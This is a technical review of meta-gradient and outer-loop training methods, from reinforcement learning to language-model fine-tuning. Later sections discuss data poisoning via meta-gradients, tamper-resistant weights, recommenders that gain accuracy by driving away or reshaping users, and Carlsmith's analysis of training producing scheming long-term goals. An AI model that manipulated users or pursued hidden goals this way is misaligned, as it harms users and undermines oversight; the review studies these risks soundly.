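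The correction's variance also grows with the number of episodes in each inner update, whereas more data normally makes an estimate less noisy. This happens because the correction has to account for every episode that influenced the learner, and each one adds noise. Evolution strategies were also noisy, but less so than the full estimate.

In a second test, the outer optimiser trained a small network to set the exploration bonus in a grid world whose rewards swapped every 6,400 steps. The length of the window mattered most. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies learned quickly, then became unstable and lost their gains. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that every estimator they tried had severe drawbacks, though they tested only a few simple problems.

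### A critic with the wrong discount

An outer optimiser can also become myopic about steps by accident. Xu and colleagues gave the outer objective its own fixed discount to keep the inner discount out of it. But many agents estimate the later part of a return with a critic, which usually learns with the inner discount. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found that using this critic in the outer objective makes the objective depend on the inner discount again.

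Suppose one move leads to a reward of 1 two steps later and another leads to a reward of 2 thirty steps later. With an outer discount of 1, the second move is worth twice as much. A critic trained with a discount of 0.95, applied from the step after the move, values the first at 0.95 and the second at 2 × 0.95²⁹, or about 0.45. An outer objective that uses this critic therefore favours the first move. The outer updates then lower the inner discount, which makes the critic undervalue distant reward even more.

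Bonnet and colleagues tested this in a toy problem where the first action determines a reward that may arrive much later. The inner discount began at 0.95, too low for the agents to find the best action. Neither standard nor bootstrapped meta-gradients raised it, so the agents settled on a short-sighted policy. These agents used exact values instead of a learned critic, so the wrong discount alone caused the failure.

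The remedy is a second output on the critic, trained with the outer discount and used only in the outer objective. With this change, both methods solved the problem. On the game Snake, where the agent must plan ahead to avoid hitting its own body, agents reached the maximum score with or without the second output, but those with it learned faster. Bonnet and colleagues deliberately started the discount too low in both tests, which may have made the bias more visible. They suggest the bias could matter on Atari games with long-delayed rewards such as Skiing, where the bootstrapped agent still scored below humans, but they did not test this.

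### When the partner is learning too

Even a window that covers a whole lifetime includes only the effects that the outer optimiser traces. If two agents learn together, the first agent's update changes what the second experiences. The second then learns something different, which in turn affects the first agent's reward. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* splits the meta-gradient into two parts accordingly. With F and P for the first agent and its partner after their updates, and F₀ for the first agent before them, it is

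dJ/dη = ∂J/∂F · ∂F/∂η + ∂J/∂P · ∂P/∂F₀ · ∂F₀/∂η.

The second part of the meta-gradient, which runs through the partner's learning, was absent from Disco103's meta-training because each agent learned alone. Some other methods, such as learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), differentiate through the partner's update. In a set of small two-player games with exact derivatives, omitting the second part changed the direction of the meta-gradient.

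The study also shows that a team's score can be a poor measure of what one agent has learned. Two simulated robots had to reach separate goals, and one of them was trained with the Disco103 update rule. Over a short run, the team's return rose by 1.07. When the experimenters paired the trained Disco103 agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. Most of the team's improvement therefore came from the partner and from habits that worked only for that pair. An outer objective based on the team's return would have credited the rule with all of it. The small games show that the missing part can matter, but they don't show how much of this result it explains.

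The ranking of methods also depended on how long the agents trained. After 131,080 steps, the Disco103 agent's return with unfamiliar partners had improved by 0.98 points less than that of an agent trained by MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams. After about eight times as many steps, Disco103 was ahead by 0.13 points. An outer optimiser that chose between the two rules after the short run would have picked the one that did worse in the long run.

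### Methods by outer horizon

Meta-training over many lifetimes does not by itself increase the number of updates ahead that the outer optimiser takes into account. Each new learner starts with fresh weights, so an update in one lifetime has no effect on the learner in the next. The learned rule carries over, and its score is an average over many learners, but each meta-gradient may still cover only a few updates.

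| Outer horizon | Examples | Effects on later reward that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | The 2018 Atari agents, RAPO | Those of the next update only | Strong short-horizon bias |
| Several updates | MAML with a few inner updates, the stock-trading agent | Those within the window | Ignores everything after the window |
| Several updates, with a target further ahead | Bootstrapped meta-learning | Those within the window, plus where the current rule leads next | Does not compare alternative futures |
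| A lifetime | OPEN and other rules trained with evolution strategies on full runs | All those that alter the lifetime's score | Noisy, and costly with many meta-parameters |
| Many lifetimes, with a short window in each | LPG, with five updates at a time | Those within each window, averaged over many learners | The rule lasts much longer than the window that shaped it |

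## Are these methods used to train large language models?

Several research papers from 2025 and 2026 apply meta-gradients to language models with two to eleven billion weights. These models are far smaller than frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading laboratories.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on good example answers, and after that apply reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding each correct solution to a maths problem. An outer optimiser can adjust how these stages combine, which data they use or which weights they start from.

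### Balancing imitation and reward

Imitating example answers keeps a model's reasoning orderly but limits it to what the examples contain. Reinforcement learning can find new solutions, but it is less stable and can overwrite what the model learned by imitation. He, Feng and Li (2025), in *AMFT*, train on both at once and use a meta-gradient to adjust the balance, μ:

loss = (1 − μ) · reinforcement-learning loss + μ · imitation loss.

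The outer objective is the reward the model earns on a separate set of validation problems. The meta-gradient is the estimated gain in validation reward from a step of pure imitation, minus the estimated gain from a step of pure reinforcement learning. If those gains are 0.03 and 0.01, the meta-gradient is positive and μ goes up. Training already computes the gradients of both losses, so the method needs only one more, the gradient of the validation reward. It needs no second derivatives, because μ only scales two existing gradients.

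The outer horizon is one update, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method myopic about updates.

The method combines the meta-gradient with a simpler rule based on entropy (how varied the model's outputs are). According to the paper, this rule increases imitation when the outputs become too varied and reduces it when they become too uniform. The paper's formula has the opposite sign, so either the description or the formula must be wrong.

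The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on 46,000 maths problems with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning ran for 500 steps, with eight attempts at each problem. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training method | Maths | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 54.6% |
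| SRFT, an earlier method that sets the balance by entropy | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| AMFT | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| AMFT without the meta-gradient | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| AMFT without the entropy rule | 55.0% | 57.5% |

The meta-gradient added 4.3 points in maths, less than the 6.3 added by the entropy rule. AMFT's lead over SRFT is small, and He and colleagues took SRFT's figures from the SRFT paper instead of running the method themselves.

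AMFT's lead was larger in a card game played by a model that has eleven billion weights and also processes images. The model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one test. Under the new rule, the model won 45.8% of games when trained with AMFT, compared with 35.2% when trained with the next-best method.

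The number μ determines how much of the model's training follows reward and how much follows human-approved examples. It could therefore affect what the model comes to pursue, even though a single number cannot store a preference for reward.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also uses a horizon of one update. Its training data consists of pairs of answers with one labelled as better, but some labels are wrong, so it trains a small network to weight the pairs. To avoid second derivatives, it moves the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the outer loss and measures how each pair's training loss changes. A pair is useful if its loss rises in the forward direction, because training on it then also lowers the outer loss.

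### Differentiating through a whole training run

Much longer horizons are possible in supervised learning. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute exact meta-gradients over thousands of updates for models with billions of weights.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves memory by repeating parts of the training. For a run of 1,024 updates, the program can divide the training into 32 segments of 32 updates and, on the first pass, save only the weights at the start of each segment. It then reruns the last segment, saves every state in it, differentiates backwards through them and deletes them. It repeats this for each earlier segment, working back to the start. It holds about 64 states at a time instead of 1,024. In the earlier example of a network with ten million weights, this reduces the stored weights from about 40 gigabytes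 to under 3. For longer runs, the program can divide the segments again, so that memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. The repeated training must match the original exactly, so the program must fix the order of the data and every random choice.

Metz and colleagues found that an exact meta-gradient can still be useless when the loss curve is jagged. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training programs, the meta-gradients were often infinite. They looked for versions of training in which small changes to the meta-parameters have steady effects. To measure this, they trained a network three times, moving the meta-parameters by the same small amount each time, and checked whether the final weights kept moving in the same direction. Widening the network, making its final outputs smaller and normalising its internal signals at an earlier point all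 helped, though these changes slightly reduced accuracy.

The main use was choosing training data, with the number of copies of each example as the meta-parameters. For each example, the program estimated how the final loss would change if training included slightly more of that example at one chosen update. It then took a random subset of the examples, added one copy of each example that was estimated to lower the loss, removed one copy of each that was estimated to raise it, and trained again.

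On DataComp-small, a competition to select data for models that match images with text, the method beat the previous best result by about as much as that result had beaten random data. Engstrom and colleagues also used it to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights. The model scored 42.5% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 41.2% when fine-tuned on all the data and 41.8% with an earlier selection method. On a reasoning test it scored 36.7%, compared with 35.2% for both alternatives. The gains were modest, and the method showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted 270,679 counts to suit only a few target examples.

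In another test, the method tuned a small image classifier's learning rate throughout training. It started from a constant rate and matched the best of more than 1,000 hand-designed schedules after 50 outer steps. Engstrom and colleagues still advise against using it for a few well-studied settings, because a search can try many schedules in parallel, while the outer steps must run one after another.

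### Starting weights for a model that keeps learning

Most language models keep their weights fixed while they read a prompt. With full attention, the standard design, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which becomes slow for long texts. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead let the model update some of its weights as it reads, by training on the text it has just seen. Their method, TTT-E2E, trains the starting weights to suit these updates, much as MAML does.

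The model attends directly to only about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting them, which changes weights in the last quarter of its layers. It therefore makes about 128 updates over a text of 128,000 tokens. During meta-training, the outer optimiser differentiates the prediction loss, averaged over the whole text, through those updates.

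Differentiating through the updates made a large difference in a small experiment with a network that had no attention. Updating the weights while reading helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but it worked almost as well as full attention when they came from meta-training.

The largest model had three billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a comparable model with full attention, and at 128,000 it processed the text 2.7 times faster. However, its updates compress the text and lose details. It found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

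TTT-E2E already had the lower loss in the first thousand tokens, before it had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that fixed weights must suit everything the text might later contain, whereas TTT-E2E's starting weights only need to suit the next stretch, because later updates will adapt them. An outer optimiser that accounts for many updates can therefore make the starting weights more specialised for that stretch. Unlike MAML's usual objective, TTT-E2E's objective counts every token, so poor early predictions raise the loss.

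Two other methods train starting weights for different purposes. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) trains a model's starting weights and step sizes so that a gradient step on plain documents helps the model answer questions about them. The questions appear only in the outer objective. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) trains a model so that one gradient step on a text has the same effect as including the text in the prompt.

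### Making weights resist retraining

Developers can also use an outer optimiser to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them, and may do so to remove safeguards or restore a harmful ability. Developers simulate this fine-tuning in the inner loop. The outer objective favours starting weights from which the fine-tuning does not restore the harmful ability, and a second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

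The outer horizon limits this protection. If the simulated fine-tuning lasts 100 updates, the objective does not reward resistance to fine-tuning that runs longer. Different data or a different learning rate could also defeat the protection, just as MAML's advantage in the two-task example disappeared when the step size changed.

Engstrom and colleagues found a similar dependence when they altered training data instead of starting weights. They used meta-gradients to change 2.5% of a set of training images so that classifiers trained on the set would perform badly. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under the training procedure they had differentiated through, and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard version of that procedure. They suggest that people could use such changes to stop others from training on their data without permission.

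### Scoring updates without differentiating through them

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built an outer loop that needs no meta-gradient. Their method, SEAL, trains a language model to write its own training data. In the main experiment, each outer step worked as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage.
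2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

With r for the reward that the updated copy earns, the gradient has the form

r · ∇ log p(self-edit | passage).

E-MAML uses the same kind of term to credit early episodes for the return after an update. The model's weights also affect the reward r because the copy's training starts from them. Zweiger and colleagues leave this effect out by treating r as fixed, so SEAL trains the model to write useful data but does not directly train its weights to be easy to update.

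The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when asked about single passages, and when asked about 200 passages it had learned in one training run.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and statements by GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
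| Passages and the model's own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which learning rate to use. The share of its self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked from those the model could solve with suitable settings.

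SEAL reinforces a model's outputs for their effect on its later weights, so it could in principle encourage the model to plan its own learning. But a habit of restating a passage as short, separate facts would be enough to explain the results without any such planning. Zweiger and colleagues think the model settled into roughly this style after two rounds of training.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model or the software around it, but both that study and SEAL allow only training data and settings for a fixed kind of update.

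SEAL has practical problems too. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it requires training and testing a copy of the model. Scored one at a time, a round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours. When the model kept the changes from successive self-edits, it gradually forgot earlier passages. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods were also unstable, so Zweiger and colleagues trained on the successful self-edits instead.

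*INFUSER* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a generator to supply training material for a learner, and scores that material with a first-order estimate of how updating the learner on it will affect the learner's performance on separate problems. Its developers consider exact differentiation through reinforcement-learning updates too computationally demanding for large language models.

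### What limits their use

Memory is a problem even for one update. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, each example in a batch needs its own adapted copy of the weights, and a batch of 16 nearly filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor. Some methods use less memory by training only a LoRA, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed.

Second derivatives add computation, and standard software handles them poorly. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass alone. Neither they nor Tandon and colleagues could use the usual fast attention programs, which do not support second derivatives. TTT-E2E trained 3.4 times more slowly than a model with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of its training, but 1.2 times faster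 on texts of 128,000 tokens.

Noisy gradients are another difficulty. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* reports that strict limits on gradient size helped because its gradients varied so much. AMFT relies on its entropy rule partly because the meta-gradient might be noisy. Reinforcement learning adds to the noise, since the reward depends on randomly sampled answers. This may be one reason the language-model experiments with long horizons use a prediction loss as the outer objective, while AMFT, which uses reward, looks only one update ahead.

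Fifty outer steps of metagradient descent also require at least fifty training runs. A laboratory can do this for a small classifier but hardly for its largest model. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using small models as stand-ins, which would work only if the same data and settings also suit the large one.

No public report appears to describe a laboratory differentiating through a model's own updates to train a frontier model. Laboratories publish few details of how they train their best models, however, so they may still use such methods. An outer loop also doesn't have to use derivatives. Engstrom and colleagues point out that even a search over standard settings is an optimisation algorithm. A laboratory that trains several small models with different settings and keeps the settings that earned the most reward is already selecting how its models learn. The horizon of this selection is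 a full training run, although it can compare far fewer options than a meta-gradient can.

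## Can an outer loop make a short-sighted learner act for later reward?

An outer loop can do this in very small problems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two tests for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* in which a learner can accept a slightly worse result now to get a better one at the next step. Learners trained only on their present results almost never did so. They often did when an outer loop repeatedly copied the most successful of many learners, even though each learner was still trained on the same loss or reward.

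Such trade-offs arise because a learner's outputs can change the data it receives later. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. Suppose a news site uses a program to predict what each user will click. The program can become more accurate by learning users' tastes, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The site's owner presumably doesn't want to lose readers, but the accuracy score is the same whichever way the program raises it. In other cases the shift is welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts.

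### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, which people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

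On the news site, a program has an incentive to drive some users away whenever others are easier to predict. The incentive stays hidden from a program whose updates ignore how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's users. An outer loop that compares programs after many days could reveal it. Even then, a program might not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard.

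This makes experiments hard to interpret, because a learner that ignores an incentive may have too little data or too small a network. The two tests are therefore simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive the training reveals. Hiding an incentive also doesn't forbid the behaviour, so a program with no revealed incentive to change its users' tastes may still change them by accident.

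### Population-based training

The main outer loop in these experiments is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Several learners train in parallel, each with its own weights and its own settings, such as the learning rate. After a fixed number of inner updates, called the interval, the outer loop compares their scores. In the version Krueger and colleagues describe, it then replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, and randomly perturbs every learner's settings. The original algorithm perturbs only the replaced learners' settings.

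The score doesn't have to be differentiable, and it can differ from the loss that the inner updates minimise. The method's main attraction is that it finds a schedule of settings within a single training run, but it is greedy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-designed schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, and that population-based training produces worse networks than those schedules do. This resembles the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found.

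### A guess that makes the next one easier

The first test is a prediction task without inputs. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² when the environment is in its noisy state and is exactly zero when it is in its quiet state. If the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the environment will be in the quiet state at the next step.

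Guessing zero for both numbers minimises the expected error on the present step. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error, but removes σ² from the error on the first number one step later. The higher guess therefore gives a lower total expected error over two steps whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. Because the present loss does not include this later reduction, gradient descent on it moves both guesses towards zero. A learner fails the test to the extent that its second guess exceeds 0.5.

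### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second test, the agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

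Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent receives no observations, and its policy is a single weight that sets the probability of each move. A policy gradient trains this weight with a discount factor of zero, so the update includes the immediate loss from cooperating but not the later gain.

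The agent passes the test by defecting, even though cooperating earns more. Krueger and colleagues had in mind a designer who deliberately makes a learner short-sighted about future steps, so that it has no incentive to influence its later data. If the learner cooperates, that precaution has failed.

### How often the learners failed

The outer loop was population-based training, which ranked populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 learners by their loss or reward at the last step of each interval. The learners passed both tests almost every time without it but often failed with it, particularly in large populations with short intervals.

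Krueger and colleagues had expected both patterns. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act against the inner updates. Large populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can then copy. The paper reports most of these results as curves, so its text gives few exact failure rates.

Learners failed the second test even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop ranks them by a single reward. From any position, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at that step. But the reward also depends on the previous move, and a learner that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated then. Ranking learners by one reward therefore partly ranks them by their earlier behaviour.

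In an example from the paper, five learners have fixed policies and no inner updates. All five cooperate until one, A, switches to defecting. After each step, the outer loop copies the best learner's weights over the worst learner's, but every learner keeps its own last move. B is the first learner to receive a copy of A's weights. Ties are broken here to keep the table short.

| Step | A | B | Each of the others | Copied after the step |
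|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | 0 | A to B |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | 0 | B to A |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | 0 | a cooperator to A |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | 0 | a cooperator to A |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | 0 | a cooperator to B |

Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. But if the outer loop follows the rules exactly, defection dies out. Defecting brings a higher reward only once, when it follows cooperation, and after that the defectors rank last.

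Cooperation cannot get started in the same way. If all five learners defect and one switches to cooperating, it earns −1 at its first step and the outer loop replaces it immediately. With an interval of two steps, it would earn 0 at the second step while the others earned −0.5, and it would spread. An outer loop with an interval of one can still preserve cooperation that already exists. In the experiments, some cooperation existed at the start because the learners' initial policies were random.

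### Separating the two causes

Population-based training could therefore reveal the incentive either by selecting over a longer period than the inner updates cover or by using the correlation between a learner's present and past moves. Krueger and colleagues tested each possibility with a different algorithm.

To test the longer period, they replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient, which adjusts the learner's weight to raise its total reward over the interval. Over T steps, each cooperative move costs 0.5, and every move except the last also brings its benefit of 1 within the interval. Always cooperating instead of always defecting therefore changes the total by

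−0.5T + (T − 1) = 0.5T − 1.

This is −0.5 for an interval of one step, 0 for two and 4 for ten. In the experiments, this outer loop produced cooperation only with intervals longer than one step, so selection over a longer period can produce cooperation without the correlation.

To test the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates how good each action is and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, though here the agent chose at random a tenth of the time. With a discount factor of zero, each estimate is just the average reward that followed the action. If an agent mostly cooperates, most of its cooperative moves come after cooperating and earn 0. If it mostly defects, most of its defections come after defecting and earn −0.5. Cooperation can therefore have as high an average as defection, even though defecting earns more whatever the previous move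 was.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, with its estimates for both actions near −0.07. An occasional random defection earned 0.5 and raised the estimate for defecting. When this made the agent switch to defecting, a series of −0.5 rewards lowered the estimate again. In the other runs, the agent settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the main experiment.

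However, this happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent with an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and set its previous move to cooperation. Without these starting conditions, Q-learning always ended in defection. This shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but the result is much narrower than the one for population-based training.

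### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, context swapping. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

When learners swap environments, one that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This raises a rival's score, and because population-based training ranks learners against each other, cooperating becomes a disadvantage. Swapping also breaks the link between a learner's present move and the previous move in its environment, which explains why it works for Q-learning too. When Krueger and colleagues swapped the environments of Q-learning agents, no agent cooperated more than half the time.

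With population-based training, context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

The third experiment is a rough model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the article to put at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The network trains to predict the clicks. The user's type then becomes more or less likely to visit again, depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article goes up. Here population-based training used 20 learners and an interval of ten steps. It ranked the learners by accuracy and copied weights without adjusting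 any settings.

Over 20 trials, the outer loop made predictions improve faster. It also made the mix of users change faster, and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix usually collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so they occur with any recommender that favours some articles over others. The experiment can only show whether an outer loop increases them. Faster learning alone would cause some increase, so they also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, and with smaller ones at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. Another possibility is that each learner's accuracy partly reflected its own users. If one learner's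 users became predictable early by chance, it would rank highly whether or not its weights had caused the change.

Context swapping had no significant effect here on the shifts under population-based training, and without an outer loop it mostly made learning harder. The rotation met the condition, since the number of learners was twice the interval. But the 20 sites start with the same users and then drift apart, so the best predictions for one site may be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method is unsuitable for environments that diverge in this way. A real news site also has only one body of readers, so there would be no copies to rotate learners through.

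### What counts as an episode

Designers usually assume that training encourages an agent to care about reward only within an episode, but the prisoner's dilemma shows that this depends on what "episode" means. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two kinds. The intuitive episode is a natural unit, such as a chess game or a conversation, after which the designer gives a reward. The incentivised episode is the span of time over which training directly penalises the agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts six months, this span can be no longer than that, because no update can respond to later consequences, but it may be much shorter.

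The definition covers only consequences that happen and then affect an update. If a manager rewards a decision today because she predicts it will bring a profit next year, that profit lies outside the incentivised episode. An agent trained this way could still come to care about the profit. As Carlsmith points out, training could then produce a long-term goal even though later results never influenced an update.

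Carlsmith discusses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent can take 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. He reports that ordinary policy gradients learn to take the 1, even though giving leads to more reward overall, because they reinforce the better action within a day and not whatever caused the day to start well. He describes his understanding as hazy, and wonders whether an unexpectedly good start might strengthen the policy that led to it. In the test by Krueger and colleagues, a reward inherited from the previous move strengthens whichever move the agent happens to make now, and these effects cancel over many steps as long as the policy is fixed.

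An outer loop can make the incentivised episode longer than the intuitive one. For example, 100 agents might collect stamps and receive a reward each evening for that day's stamps. Gradient descent updates them every ten days, and every fifty days an outer loop replaces the 50 worst agents with copies of the 50 best. If an agent spends a day on advertising that brings in stamps three weeks later, it earns less reward that day, so the inner updates discourage advertising. The outer loop can favour it because the extra stamps can arrive before the next comparison. Researchers disagree about whether the advertising agents it selects would pursue stamps as a goal or only repeat habits that had worked.

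Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and the outer loop keeps the one that does best in the last game. He adds that this selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent, depending on the details. The tests fit that view, since failures were most common with large populations and frequent comparisons. The reinforcement-learning experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues used only 10 to 80 learners and allowed a good deal of ordinary learning between comparisons. Researchers also apply selection when they try several algorithms and keep the best, but Carlsmith considers this weak enough to ignore when he estimates how likely training is to produce agents that scheme for power.

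### Would a meta-gradient do the same?

Population-based training can copy a cooperative learner's weights directly. Krueger and colleagues note that this gives it more control than most forms of meta-learning have, and that it acts many times within one run. A meta-gradient usually changes the weights only through the inner updates, so whether it could make the agent cooperate depends on what it adjusts.

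The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to work this out. Let q be the probability of cooperating, α the learning rate and γ the inner discount factor. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and brings 1 a step later, so an ordinary policy gradient changes the agent's weight, on average, by

α · q(1 − q) · (γ − 0.5).

When γ is zero, the change is always towards defection. Suppose the outer objective is the average reward over a long stretch of play after the update. This average rises with q.

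| What the meta-gradient adjusts | Likely effect in this test |
|---|---|
| Learning rate α | Falls towards zero, which slows the move to defection but cannot reverse it |
| Discount factor γ | Rises, and once it passes 0.5 the agent learns to cooperate |
| Starting weight | Moves towards near-certain cooperation |

In the last case, the inner updates still push towards defection, but at q = 0.99 they are about 25 times smaller than at q = 0.5. An agent that starts at q = 0.99 will therefore cooperate for a long time. This is the closest a meta-gradient comes to copying a cooperator's weights. A learned update rule such as LPG might go further, because it could learn to credit a move for the reward at the next step even when the discount factor is zero.

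In the two tests, population-based training tuned only the learning rate. This calculation suggests that tuning it with a meta-gradient instead could have delayed defection but not taught the agents to cooperate. If so, the failures that Krueger and colleagues observed would depend on copying weights, which most meta-gradient methods do not do.

No published study appears to have run either test with a true meta-gradient. The outer policy gradient used by Krueger and colleagues resembles one, but it adjusts the agent's weight directly and does not differentiate through the inner updates. The closest experiment is the delayed-reward problem of Bonnet and colleagues, where the meta-gradient raised the inner discount factor once the outer objective valued late reward correctly. This result supports the second row of the table, although the discount factor could vary only between 0.9 and 1. The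 late reward also came within a single episode, and the designers wanted the agent to get it, so the experiment did not test whether a meta-gradient would reveal an incentive that designers meant to hide.

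## Is the best inner reward the same as the designer's reward?

The best inner reward is often different from the designer's reward. An agent with a short life or a limited view of its surroundings can earn more of the designer's reward by learning from a different reward. The example with the target η showed this for a learner with a single weight. The main theory for agents that act is in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009).

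### The optimal reward framework

A reward function usually both evaluates an agent's behaviour and guides it (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012, *Strong Mitigation*). The optimal reward framework uses a separate function for each role. The designer's reward, which the papers call fitness or extrinsic reward, evaluates the agent and provides the outer objective. The agent learns from the inner reward, which the papers call internal or intrinsic reward.

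The definition starts with an agent A, a set R of inner rewards that it could use, and a range of environments. Fitness F gives a score to h, the complete history of an agent's life. The optimal inner reward is

r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h),

where the average covers many environments and many lives of A learning from r. To estimate it for one candidate r, we place a new agent in a random environment, let it learn from r until its life ends, count the fitness it earned, and repeat. The outer horizon is therefore a whole lifetime. The agent's learning algorithm, senses and memory are all part of A, so two agents in the same world can have different optimal rewards.

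The set R always includes the designer's own reward, so on average r* can't do worse than that reward. We need experiments to find out whether it does better.

### Food, water and boxes

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners change between lives. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, which earns one point of fitness. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent used Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 inner rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst.

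| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Best inner reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first two rows matter most. They show that a hungry agent gets 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty, although the designer doesn't care about thirst. Every inner reward that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because under some rewards the agent was thirsty far less often but had too little time left to eat.

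Water is equally useful in every life, so the inner reward can encode that. Each agent has to learn where food and water are, because their locations differ between lives.

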